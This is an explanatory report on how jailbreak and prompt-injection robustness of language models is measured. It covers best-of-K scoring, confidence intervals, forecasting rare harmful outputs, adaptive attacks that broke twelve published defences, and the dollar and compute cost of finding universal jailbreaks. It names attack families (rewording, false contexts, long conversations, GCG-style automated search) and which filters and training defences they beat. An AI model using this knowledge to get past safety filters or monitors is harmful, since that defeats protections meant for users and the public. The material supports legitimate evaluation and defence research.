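
The threat model should determine which scoring rule to use. One-shot scoring suits a test of how a model responds to people who ask once and give up, while best-of-K suits a test against someone who keeps trying. K can be set too high, however. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes tests with 200 attempts per scenario as deliberately permissive, partly because repeated attempts make a real attacker easier to detect.

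### Why the average is not enough

A one-shot rate is an average over requests, and the best-of-K rate can't be worked out from it alone. If request *i* has its own success probability *p*ᵢ, then across N requests

$$\text{best-of-}K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

The table shows three invented chatbots, all with a one-shot rate of 1%.

| How the failures are spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
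|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request fails 1% of the time | 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| A tenth of requests fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| One request in 100 always fails, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a given average, the best-of-K rate is highest when attacks are equally likely to succeed on every request. When successes are concentrated on a few requests, many of them come on requests the attacker has already broken. The developer of the third chatbot has a short list of requests to fix, but the developer of the first does not, because an attack on any request will eventually succeed.

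To tell these chatbots apart, a tester has to send each request many times and keep every result. If a request gets *c* harmful responses in *n* attempts, the tester can estimate its best-of-K rate, for any K up to *n*, as the share of all possible groups of K attempts that include at least one success:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{K}\bigg/\binom{n}{K}$$

For example, two successes in 100 attempts give an estimate of 19% for best-of-10. The rate for the whole test is the average of these estimates over all requests.

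### A score of 0.89 against a score of 0.31

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed the two rules. The comparison came from Huang and colleagues, who introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies settings such as temperature. They reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for it on Llama 2 13B Chat, an old Meta model. They reported only 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known attack that adds a string of characters to the request and improves the string step by step.

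Huang and colleagues collected eight responses under each of 49 settings for their own attack, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it succeeded. For GCG, they ran 500 optimization steps but generated only one response per request, from the final string.

Generation Exploitation's 0.89 is roughly a best-of-392 score, while GCG's 0.31 is based on a single attempt. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would almost certainly count as a success for Generation Exploitation and a failure for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical study that measures survival after two years for a new treatment and after three for the old one. A fairer test would have used 392 of GCG's 500 strings and generated a response for each. The published figures don't show which attack would have scored higher in that test.

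### How far plain repetition goes

To check how much the settings themselves mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under every setting. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but gave others a small chance where they had almost none. A request with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts, so these small gains raised the best-of-49 rate more than the losses lowered it. The smaller 7B model's one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature.

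Chouldechova and colleagues also reran the baseline from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues had allowed each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request but sent the unaltered requests only once. On Llama 2 7B, the unaltered requests succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each one 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, the success rate was 83%.

The best jailbreak in the original study scored 0.88 on that model, with a margin of error of 0.04, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. Making 50 attempts also gives a judge 50 chances to mistake a harmless response for a harmful one. Still, most of the jailbreaks seem to have done worse than repeating the request. Anyone who introduces a new jailbreak with a best-of-K score should show that it beats repetition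 with the same K.

Readers often can't tell how a paper calculated its attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define the rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Some researchers use "Top-1" for the share of requests that at least one attack breaks, while others use it for the success rate of the single best attack across all requests. If two attacks each break a different half of the requests, the Top-1 rate is 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

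### Best-of-N scaling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that tries a request repeatedly, making a random change to it before each attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend this method as a stronger baseline than repeating the same words. The share of requests for which the attack succeeded also grew predictably with the number of attempts, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A tester could therefore measure the success rate over a small number of attempts and project it for larger numbers.

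A steady climb of this kind makes sense if requests differ widely in difficulty. Suppose their success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share still unbroken after K attempts is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^K\,dp = \frac{1}{K+1}$$

which is about 9% after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. The easy requests break first, so progress slows as the hard ones make up more of what remains. If every request had the same probability, the unbroken share would shrink much faster.

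Jones and colleagues extended this approach from whole benchmarks to individual requests by forecasting the risk from each one. A curve for a whole benchmark doesn't show which request will next elicit a harmful output.

### A developer's attempt curve

Some developers publish success rates for several values of K. Anthropic's figures come from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for an AI agent in something it will read, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection differs from a user asking for harmful help, but attempts are counted in the same way.

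The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, describes a Gray Swan benchmark that scored models after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Anthropic gives the results in a chart, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* puts the model's attack success rates at 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%. If every case had a 4.7% chance of breaking on each independent attempt, the rates after 10 and 100 attempts would be 38% and 99%. The reported rate after 100 attempts is far lower, so some cases must be much harder to break than others.

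These results fit a very simple model in which 63% of the cases break on 7.5% of attempts and the other 37% never break. The expected rates would then be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Many other patterns would fit three numbers, and the curve would also flatten if later attempts were too similar to earlier ones. But if this model is about right, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would do hardly any better than one with 100. The 4.7% overstates the danger from a typical attack, because Gray Swan chose attacks that had already worked on several models.

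VentureBeat reported the same three figures for Opus 4.5 but wrongly described them as results from a coding test. In the system card's coding test, Anthropic reports a success rate of 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200 for Opus 4.5 when the model reasoned at length before acting.

Anthropic later dropped the benchmark because its models were scoring close to the maximum. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports these results from Gray Swan's replacement:

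| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Fable 5.1's failures were again concentrated in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. After 15 attempts, the rate was 4.1% in those tasks, 0.3% in coding and zero in tasks that use other tools. These percentages can't be compared with Opus 4.5's, because the attacks are different. Even Opus 5's result changed between versions of the new benchmark. In July Anthropic had reported 2.0% after 15 attempts, less than half the later figure. Before the later figure was reported, Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks, and Anthropic had begun to run the test with classifiers that pass some requests to an older model.

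A tester can also show whether successes are concentrated in a few scenarios by reporting both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. Anthropic did this for Opus 5, using an automated attacker with 200 attempts per scenario. In coding, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and 13 of 40 scenarios had at least one success. In computer use, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, but all of the roughly 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where the attack must have worked about 7.5% of the time. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about nine of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one success.

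### Confidence intervals

The invented chatbot that gave harmful responses to 6 of 200 requests had a failure rate of 3%. Another 200 requests of the same kind might have produced three failures or ten. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If a tester repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The usual formula, for an observed rate *p̂* from *n* independent requests, is

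$$\hat{p}\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

If a chatbot fails on 6 of 200 requests, the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a failure rate of 3% plus or minus 2.4 percentage points. This formula works badly when failures are few, so statisticians often prefer the Wilson interval, which runs from 1.4% to 6.4% here. For a second chatbot with ten failures, or 5%, the Wilson interval runs from 2.7% to 9.0%. The two intervals overlap so much that the tester can't tell from these results which chatbot is safer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 3% and 5%, the tester would need about 1,500 requests for each chatbot.

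Small differences between scores in published tables are often within the margin of error. In one of the election integrity tests in the Fable 5.1 system card, run without a system prompt, Anthropic reports scores between 88% and 93% for five models, with margins of error of 4 to 6 points. The table marks the highest score in bold, but the results don't support a ranking.

In the Opus 4.5 card, extra safeguards seemed to make the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 easier to attack. Anthropic reports that after 200 attempts, the attacker had broken 85.7% of computer-use scenarios without the safeguards and 92.9% with them. Those percentages match 12 and 13 scenarios out of 14, so the two results differ by a single scenario. When a similar reversal appeared for Opus 5, Anthropic said it amounted to one extra success in 2,800 attempts and called it indistinguishable from noise.

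Very low rates need the same caution, even when they come from thousands of runs. On the new prompt-injection benchmark, Fable 5.1 handled 5,471 runs itself, and attackers succeeded in four of them (0.07%). An older model took over in another 1,653 runs, and attackers succeeded in one (0.06%). Anthropic concludes that handing requests to the older model doesn't weaken the defences on this benchmark. But one success in 1,653 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to 0.34%, so the older model could be several times easier to attack without this test showing it.

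A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. It doesn't get wider if the judge makes mistakes or if the test requests differ from those that real users send.

### Repeated and related requests

The usual formula for the margin of error assumes that every result is independent, which is often wrong. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each, without the safeguards that separate Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1, and the model refused 90.3% of the time. If all 610 results were independent, the margin of error would be 2.3 points. If the model always responded to the same request the same way, the repeats would add no information, and the margin for 61 results would be 7.4 points.

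The truth is normally somewhere between these extremes. If each request has *m* results and the correlation between them is *ρ*, then *n* results are worth about

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 610 results are worth about 111, and the margin is 5.5 points. This affects the conclusions. Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the time in the same test, 6.7 points less often. That gap is convincing if the results are independent but could be luck if there are really only 61 of them.

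Requests on the same topic, like near-copies, provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated requests. The tester can allow for this by calculating a rate for each topic and basing the confidence interval on how much those rates vary. Alternatively, the cluster bootstrap draws a random set of whole topics from the test, with replacement, thousands of times and recalculates the overall rate each time. The spread of these rates shows how much the result depends on which topics were in the test.

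Repeating requests helps estimate best-of-K rates, but it is a poor substitute for adding more requests. Running the 61 coding requests 100 times each would measure very precisely how a model responds to those 61, but would reveal little about how it responds to new malicious requests.

### Variation between runs

Repeating the entire test with the same requests shows how much the score varies between runs. Some variation can remain even when the tester turns off random word choice. Chouldechova and colleagues used a setting that should have produced identical text each time, but Llama 2 sometimes gave slightly different responses. They suspect the cause was how their software divided the model among several processors.

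Repeating a test can't reveal a mistake that affects every run, so testers also need to record the exact settings and check that the model used them. For example, Gray Swan discovered that some of its earlier tests of Claude models had used extended reasoning, despite being labelled as running without it, because a default setting had changed. Anthropic published corrected results.

### Comparing two models on the same requests

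A tester who gives two models the same requests should compare their results request by request. Suppose chatbot A fails on 12 of 200 requests and chatbot B on 20, a gap of 4 percentage points. If the tester treats the two results as separate samples, the margin of error on the gap is 5.3 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

Now suppose that ten of the requests broke both chatbots. Those ten don't help to separate A from B, and neither do the requests that both handled safely. Of the remaining 12, two broke only A and ten broke only B. If the chatbots were equally safe, each of the 12 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. The margin on the gap shrinks from 5.3 points to 3.3 with no extra requests.

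Pairing helps because some requests are hard for every model, and a paired comparison removes that shared difficulty. The gain disappears if the models fail on unrelated requests. If only two requests had made both chatbots fail, the margin would have been 5.2 points, almost the same as without pairing. Pairing also requires the result for each request, which a table of averages doesn't contain.

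### When a test finds no failures

With zero failures, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, which is absurd. The tester can instead look for the highest failure rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing no failures in *n* independent trials:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if there are no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. No failures in 300 trials gives an upper bound of about 1%.

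The estimated failure rate also depends on what counts as a trial. With extended reasoning, Opus 4.5 withstood all 200 attempts at every computer-use scenario in Anthropic's test. If there were 14 scenarios, as the percentages for other models imply, the rule of three for 2,800 attempts would put the failure rate below about 0.1%. But an exact calculation treating each scenario as one trial shows that as many as 19% of similar scenarios could still be breakable.

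An upper bound of 1% is also weak reassurance for a popular product. If people sent it a million harmful requests a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 harmful responses daily. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a 2026 study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, attacked three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. Even if a test of that size found no failures, the bound would be 0.04%, which still allows nearly 400 harmful responses per million requests. A bound of one in a million would require three million trials without a failure.

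### Forecasting rare behaviours

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to estimate such rare failures from much smaller tests. An ordinary test records only whether a response was harmful, so a request with a 1% chance of failure usually looks the same as one with no chance. They instead measured each request's probability of producing a harmful response, which they call the elicitation probability, and studied how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases.

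They first convert each request's probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small values. Then they take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

$$\log\frac{1}{n} \approx a\,\psi_n + b$$

Here ψₙ is the score that only one request in *n* exceeds, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. Extending the line to a larger *n* forecasts the score of the riskiest request in a larger group. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

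In an invented test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest one in 100 has a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful response, and the riskiest one in 1,000 has a 1-in-100 chance. Sending each request once would most likely produce no harmful responses. But the chance rises from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², which halves the exponent. If the straight-line trend continues, the exponent will halve again with each tenfold increase in requests, so the forecast is a 1-in-10 chance for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and about 1 in 3 for the riskiest of 100,000.

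To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model without refusal training write requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, generating 100,000 requests from each prompt. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. But many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. Of the forecasts, 34% were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

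They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response when every request is sent once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The chance of at least one failure across many requests follows the best-of-K formula, except that each request has its own probability of failure. This chance can be high even when no single request is very risky. For example, 100,000 requests that each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of failure produce at least one failure 63% of the time.

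In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a more realistic check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 requests and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time. That is encouraging, but searching for a keyword is a crude way to identify harmful responses, and generating a million responses takes a lot of compute.

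The method also depends on the ten riskiest requests in the test, so an unlucky sample can tilt the line. Jones and colleagues checked groups of requests at most about a thousand times the size of the test. They expect the line to continue to the billions of requests that deployed models handle, but checking that would have cost too much.

Above all, they assume that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones. A developer might roughly meet this assumption for ordinary users by sampling from past traffic. The assumption fails for attackers who study the model's refusals and change their requests in response, because their later requests will not resemble the ones in the test.

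## Testing against attackers who adapt

A model may refuse every request in a fixed test and still comply when someone reads its refusals and tries a different approach. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts to beat the specific defence being tested. These attacks take a lot of resources to run, and the results depend on the attacker's skill as well as on the model. Many testers therefore use easier tests.

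### What plain requests and old attacks miss

The easiest test is to send harmful requests in plain words. While preparing its July 2026 leaderboard, FAR.AI sent 360 requests about weapons and hacking to each of four models, repeating each request ten times, according to the full report, *AI Security Leaderboard*. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each gave harmful help with only one of the 360, so they looked equally safe on this test. But of 1,000 jailbreaks the researchers assembled at random, 18 worked reliably on Gemini and none on GPT-5.6 Sol.

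A slightly harder test uses a list of jailbreaks that worked in the past. A model that fails it has a serious problem. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But passing shows only that the model resists the listed attacks, which its developer may have blocked one by one.

### Kinds of attack

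Most jailbreaks belong to four broad families. Some reword the request, for example by translating or encoding it. Some place it in a false context, such as a story, an invented job or a claim of official permission. Others spread it over a long conversation that starts harmlessly. The fourth family is automated search, in which a program tries many versions of a prompt and uses the results to choose the next ones. Attackers often combine these methods.

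Some automated searches use a model's internal calculations to find the change to the prompt that would help the attack most. GCG, the attack that adds a string of characters to a request, works this way, so it needs a model whose internals the attacker can see. Other searches need only the model's responses and often have a second language model rewrite the prompt after each refusal.

An automated search may not test a defence fairly, even though it reacts to its target. A search that can only produce strings of odd characters will fail against a filter for odd characters, however long it runs, but a person who knew about the filter would switch to ordinary sentences.

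### No attack or defence won everywhere

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues used HarmBench to run 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, all now old. Earlier papers on jailbreaks had used at least nine different test procedures, so nobody could tell which attacks were best. In the HarmBench tests, every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, but none of the models resisted all the attacks.

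A developer who tests with a single attack method could get a flattering result, by luck or by choice. Averaging over many methods doesn't fully solve this, because an attacker can choose the one that works best. If nine attacks fail and the tenth works nearly every time, the average success rate is about 10%, but anyone who finds the tenth attack can get harmful help at will.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model to resist GCG, using attacks that they kept updating during training. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against this model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B, one of the most robust models in the comparison. The training also helped against other attacks, but less against those unlike GCG.

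Within six model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, larger models were no harder to break than smaller ones. This contradicted Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker study, in which models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. Some families were much harder to break than others, so training methods probably mattered much more than size.

Later evidence suggests that general ability doesn't provide much protection either. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public contest. Differences in test scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into them.

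### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

The most direct evidence for adaptive testing comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 recent defences. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero, usually based on tests with old attacks or general-purpose searches not adapted to the defence.

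In all the new attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposed prompts, tested them and used the most promising ones to write the next batch. In one version, a language model learned from rewards to write better prompts, and in another, a program generated new prompts from the most successful ones. The researchers also tried a method based on the target model's internal calculations, but found it unreliable, and ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work.

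| Kind of defence | Results of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Above 95% success against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 98% against RPO |
| Training on known attacks | 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 96% against MetaSecAlign |
| Separate filters | Above 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% against PIGuard |
| Hidden checks that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, 76% against MELON, rising to 95% when the attacker knew its design |

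The same defences had performed very well against fixed attacks. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of the attacks in a standard benchmark, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1%. The result for MELON also shows how much a defence can depend on attackers not knowing how it works. MELON's designers had published its method, so a serious attacker could be expected to know it.

Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The researchers tested the others with prompt injection. They also tested each defence alone, although large developers combine several. When they attacked the filters, they showed the attacker the filter's confidence in each verdict, which a commercial product might not reveal. The failures are real, though, because the researchers read every successful attack to check that it hadn't merely fooled the judge.

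On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants 100%. The comparison favours the humans, because a case counted as broken if any of them broke it. It still shows that many people trying can break a defence that withstands a good automated attack.

Nasr and colleagues ask anyone who evaluates a defence to assume that the attacker knows how it works and has plenty of computing power. They want testers to treat automated attacks as a minimum and also to recruit human attackers, who should be given full details of the defence. Researchers who propose a defence should spend time trying to break it themselves, since they know its weak points best, and should make it easy for others to try. Passing these tests would still not prove the defence secure, because in their view an evaluation can only show that the testers' best attempts to break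 it failed.

Adapting the attack doesn't always make a large difference. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compared attacks tailored to a defence with attacks chosen without regard to it. On Gemma 3, the risk remaining after the defence was 0.87 with tailored attacks and 0.57 with the others. On Qwen 3.8 it was 0.04 with both, and tailored attacks did slightly worse when the attacker had fewer trials to choose from. A tester can't know in advance which pattern a model will follow.

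### Measuring effort instead of success

Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken, not how hard it was to break them. The best current models may all be breakable. By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. If skilled attackers always succeed eventually, their success rate is 100% for every model and doesn't help anyone choose between them.

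Cryptographers estimate a code's work factor, the amount of computation needed to break it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue for doing the same with language models. They imagine one model that helps with a defamatory article on the first attempt and another that refuses nine times before complying on the tenth. Both have an attack success rate of 100% after ten attempts, but the second takes ten times as many attempts to break.

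The simplest measure of effort is the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes reporting how many attempts an attacker would need to succeed on, say, 90% of harmful requests, and projects that number from a smaller test. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures the time until the first jailbreak using survival analysis, the statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. This method includes data from attacks that ran out of budget without succeeding, just as a medical study includes patients who are still alive when it ends.

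But one attempt can take far more effort than another. A person may spend a day on a single prompt, while a program sends thousands. Other researchers have therefore measured effort in hours of expert work, in money or in computation.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In tests on biological misuse, they took 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later, a roughly 40-fold difference. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) calls this real progress but describes the measure as "pretty rough".

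One reason is that the measured time excludes work done by other people. The experts broke the first model with an attack that was already public, but they had to invent one for the second. Ten minutes is a fair estimate of how long an attacker who knew about the public attack would need to break the first model, but it doesn't show how hard the attack was to discover. The attackers also change. Davies says the institute's team has developed more sophisticated methods whenever defences have improved. If the team was better by the time it tested the second model, the 40-fold difference understates how much the safeguards had improved.

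The time needed to break a model also depends heavily on the subject. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Developers have concentrated their defences on a few severe dangers, so a long time in one domain is weak evidence of robustness in others. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than its experts, though it gives no figure.

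Developers use similar measures. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a defence built by Anthropic, asked outside red teamers to report how long each jailbreak took to develop. Self-reported times are hard to check, especially when someone spent weeks learning what works before they began timing.

### What a universal jailbreak costs

FAR.AI measured effort in dollars. It first broke public jailbreaks into 67 components and combined them according to fixed rules, which allow more than 100 million jailbreaks. A program picked 1,000 of these at random. An experienced red teamer built another 500, choosing components that tend to work.

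The 360 harmful requests cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain has 72 requests, half of them technical and half more general. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one domain.

Running every jailbreak on every request would have taken 540,000 conversations per model, so the researchers tested in three stages. They tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than four. They tested the remaining jailbreaks on another 24 requests, again requiring success on at least half, and ran those that passed on all 72. The first stage needs few conversations and makes few serious mistakes. A jailbreak that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing it, while one that works on 20% has a 6% chance.

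The final stage matters because a short test can make a mediocre jailbreak look universal. In its red teaming, *Constitutional Classifiers++* treated an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of eight questions, which is also three quarters. An attack that works half the time has a 14% chance of reaching three quarters on eight questions, but almost no chance on 72.

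| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,200 |

For Grok and Gemini, the cost is the amount spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker with some experience could do much better than random search. On Grok, 77% of the expert's jailbreaks were universal, compared with 6% of those from the random search. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 2%.

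The exact prices depend on the method. FAR.AI also estimated the cost for an attacker who tests one jailbreak at a time, gives up quickly on bad ones and stops at the first that proves reliable:

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt}\times\text{attempts per jailbreak}\times\text{jailbreaks tried before one works}$$

By this estimate, finding a universal jailbreak for one domain costs $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, excluding biology, where the random search found none for either model. An attacker who skipped the quick first check would pay several times more. The models ranked in the same order in all of FAR.AI's variations, but the ranking of domains changed. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, and the most expensive of the four by the second estimate, at $206. The second estimate gives less weight to near-duplicate or barely reliable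 jailbreaks, which may explain the difference.

FAR.AI's full report doesn't support the claim in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that $58 bought an attack that worked on Grok in every domain. A jailbreak needed to work in only one domain to count, and no jailbreak of either kind was universal for biology on Grok 4.5.

### How finding nothing gives a minimum price

FAR.AI's minimum of $14,200 comes from the rule of three. If 1,000 random jailbreaks all fail, the rule puts the share of working ones below about 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, so an attacker picking at random would have to try at least 333 on average. If each costs *c* to test, then after *n* failures

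$$\text{average cost of finding one} \;\ge\; \frac{n}{3}\times c$$

At $40 per jailbreak, the minimum would be about $13,300. FAR.AI's calculation follows the same reasoning with its own estimate of the testing costs.

This is a minimum for the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If exactly 3 in 1,000 jailbreaks worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100 tries, for at most $4,000 in this example. FAR.AI's statement that an attacker "will have to spend at least" $14,200 is therefore too strong.

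The minimum also depends on how long the tester searched. Ten thousand failed attempts would have raised it tenfold without any change in the model. FAR.AI gives the same minimum, $14,200, for biology on Grok and Gemini and for every domain on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because its search found no working attack in any of these cases, so the figure doesn't indicate which of these defences is strongest.

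Errors by the judges may have hidden some universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI counted a response as harmful only if all three of its automated judges agreed, and together they missed 24% of the responses that people had labelled as successful jailbreaks. If they missed the same share for every jailbreak, one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI accepts that it may have undercounted jailbreaks, but sees no sign that this changes the ranking.

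The most important limit is that none of the attacks adapted. Each was fixed in advance, though some included a scripted follow-up message. FAR.AI left out methods that learn from a model's refusals because they cost too much at this scale, although it says they can be especially effective against the strongest models. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said the test was deliberately not the hardest possible, in an interview described in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* The dollar figures are also based on an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

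For this reason, FAR.AI treats its results as a test of whether a model meets a minimum standard. Under its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds FAR.AI tested should reliably get help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Other developers already use defences that meet this standard, so a company whose model fails has little excuse. A model that passes may still be easy to break in some other way.

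A model may also have jailbreaks that aren't universal. According to the security company F5 (2026), Anthropic described the Amazon researchers' technique against Fable 5 as narrow and non-universal. A narrow jailbreak can still matter if the one thing it unlocks is dangerous enough. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use.

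FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as new models came out, but in November its announcement still gave the July results. All four developers' models change quickly, so the prices shouldn't be applied to successors such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Counting computation

Dollar costs change whenever a company changes its prices, and an expensive model looks harder to break simply because each attempt costs more. Ehghaghi and colleagues avoid the first problem by counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those of any model that helps write the prompts. They plot the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the computation used, then find how much computation the attack needs to succeed on half of them.

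The study tested ten small open models with three attacks: a language model that keeps rewriting the prompt, a set of ready-made templates, and GCG. The table gives some of the HarmBench results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, with computation measured in trillions of operations.

| Model size (parameters) | GCG: computation to break half | GCG: broken after 10 steps | Templates: computation to break half | Templates: broken after 10 steps |
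|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 8 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 23 | 94% |

The largest model took 20 times as much computation to break with GCG as the smallest. But GCG runs the target model more than 100 times at each step, and the largest model, which is about 15 times the size of the smallest, needs about 15 times as much computation per run. Most of the increase would therefore occur even if the largest model resisted no better. The fall in the success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence of greater resistance. The largest model was hardly safer against the templates, which need much less computation.

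Extra safety training lowered the rewriting attack's success rate on Qwen3 4B from 98% of requests to 75%, but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this happened because the training used attacks in natural language, which GCG's strings of characters don't resemble. The effort needed to break the safety-trained model with templates varied about fivefold by subject, with harassment requiring the most and cybercrime the least.

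Some of the models appear never to reach 50% under GCG, but this is weak evidence that they are robust, because the researchers stopped after ten steps and GCG normally runs for 500. They also didn't adapt any of the attacks to the models' defences, and they acknowledge that doing so would probably have lowered the measured robustness.

### Telling a strong defence from a weak attacker

A failed attack is good evidence for a defence only if the attacker would probably have broken a weaker one. Suppose an attacker breaks weak defences with probability *d* and never breaks strong ones. After a failed attack, the odds that the defence is strong become

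$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before}\times\frac{1}{1-d}$$

Suppose a defence has a 10% chance of being strong before it is tested. If an attacker who breaks 90% of weak defences fails to break it, that chance rises to 53%. If the attacker breaks only 20% of weak defences, the chance rises to 12%. The evaluations that Nasr and colleagues criticized were close to the second case or worse, since most had found almost nothing wrong with defences that better attackers then broke.

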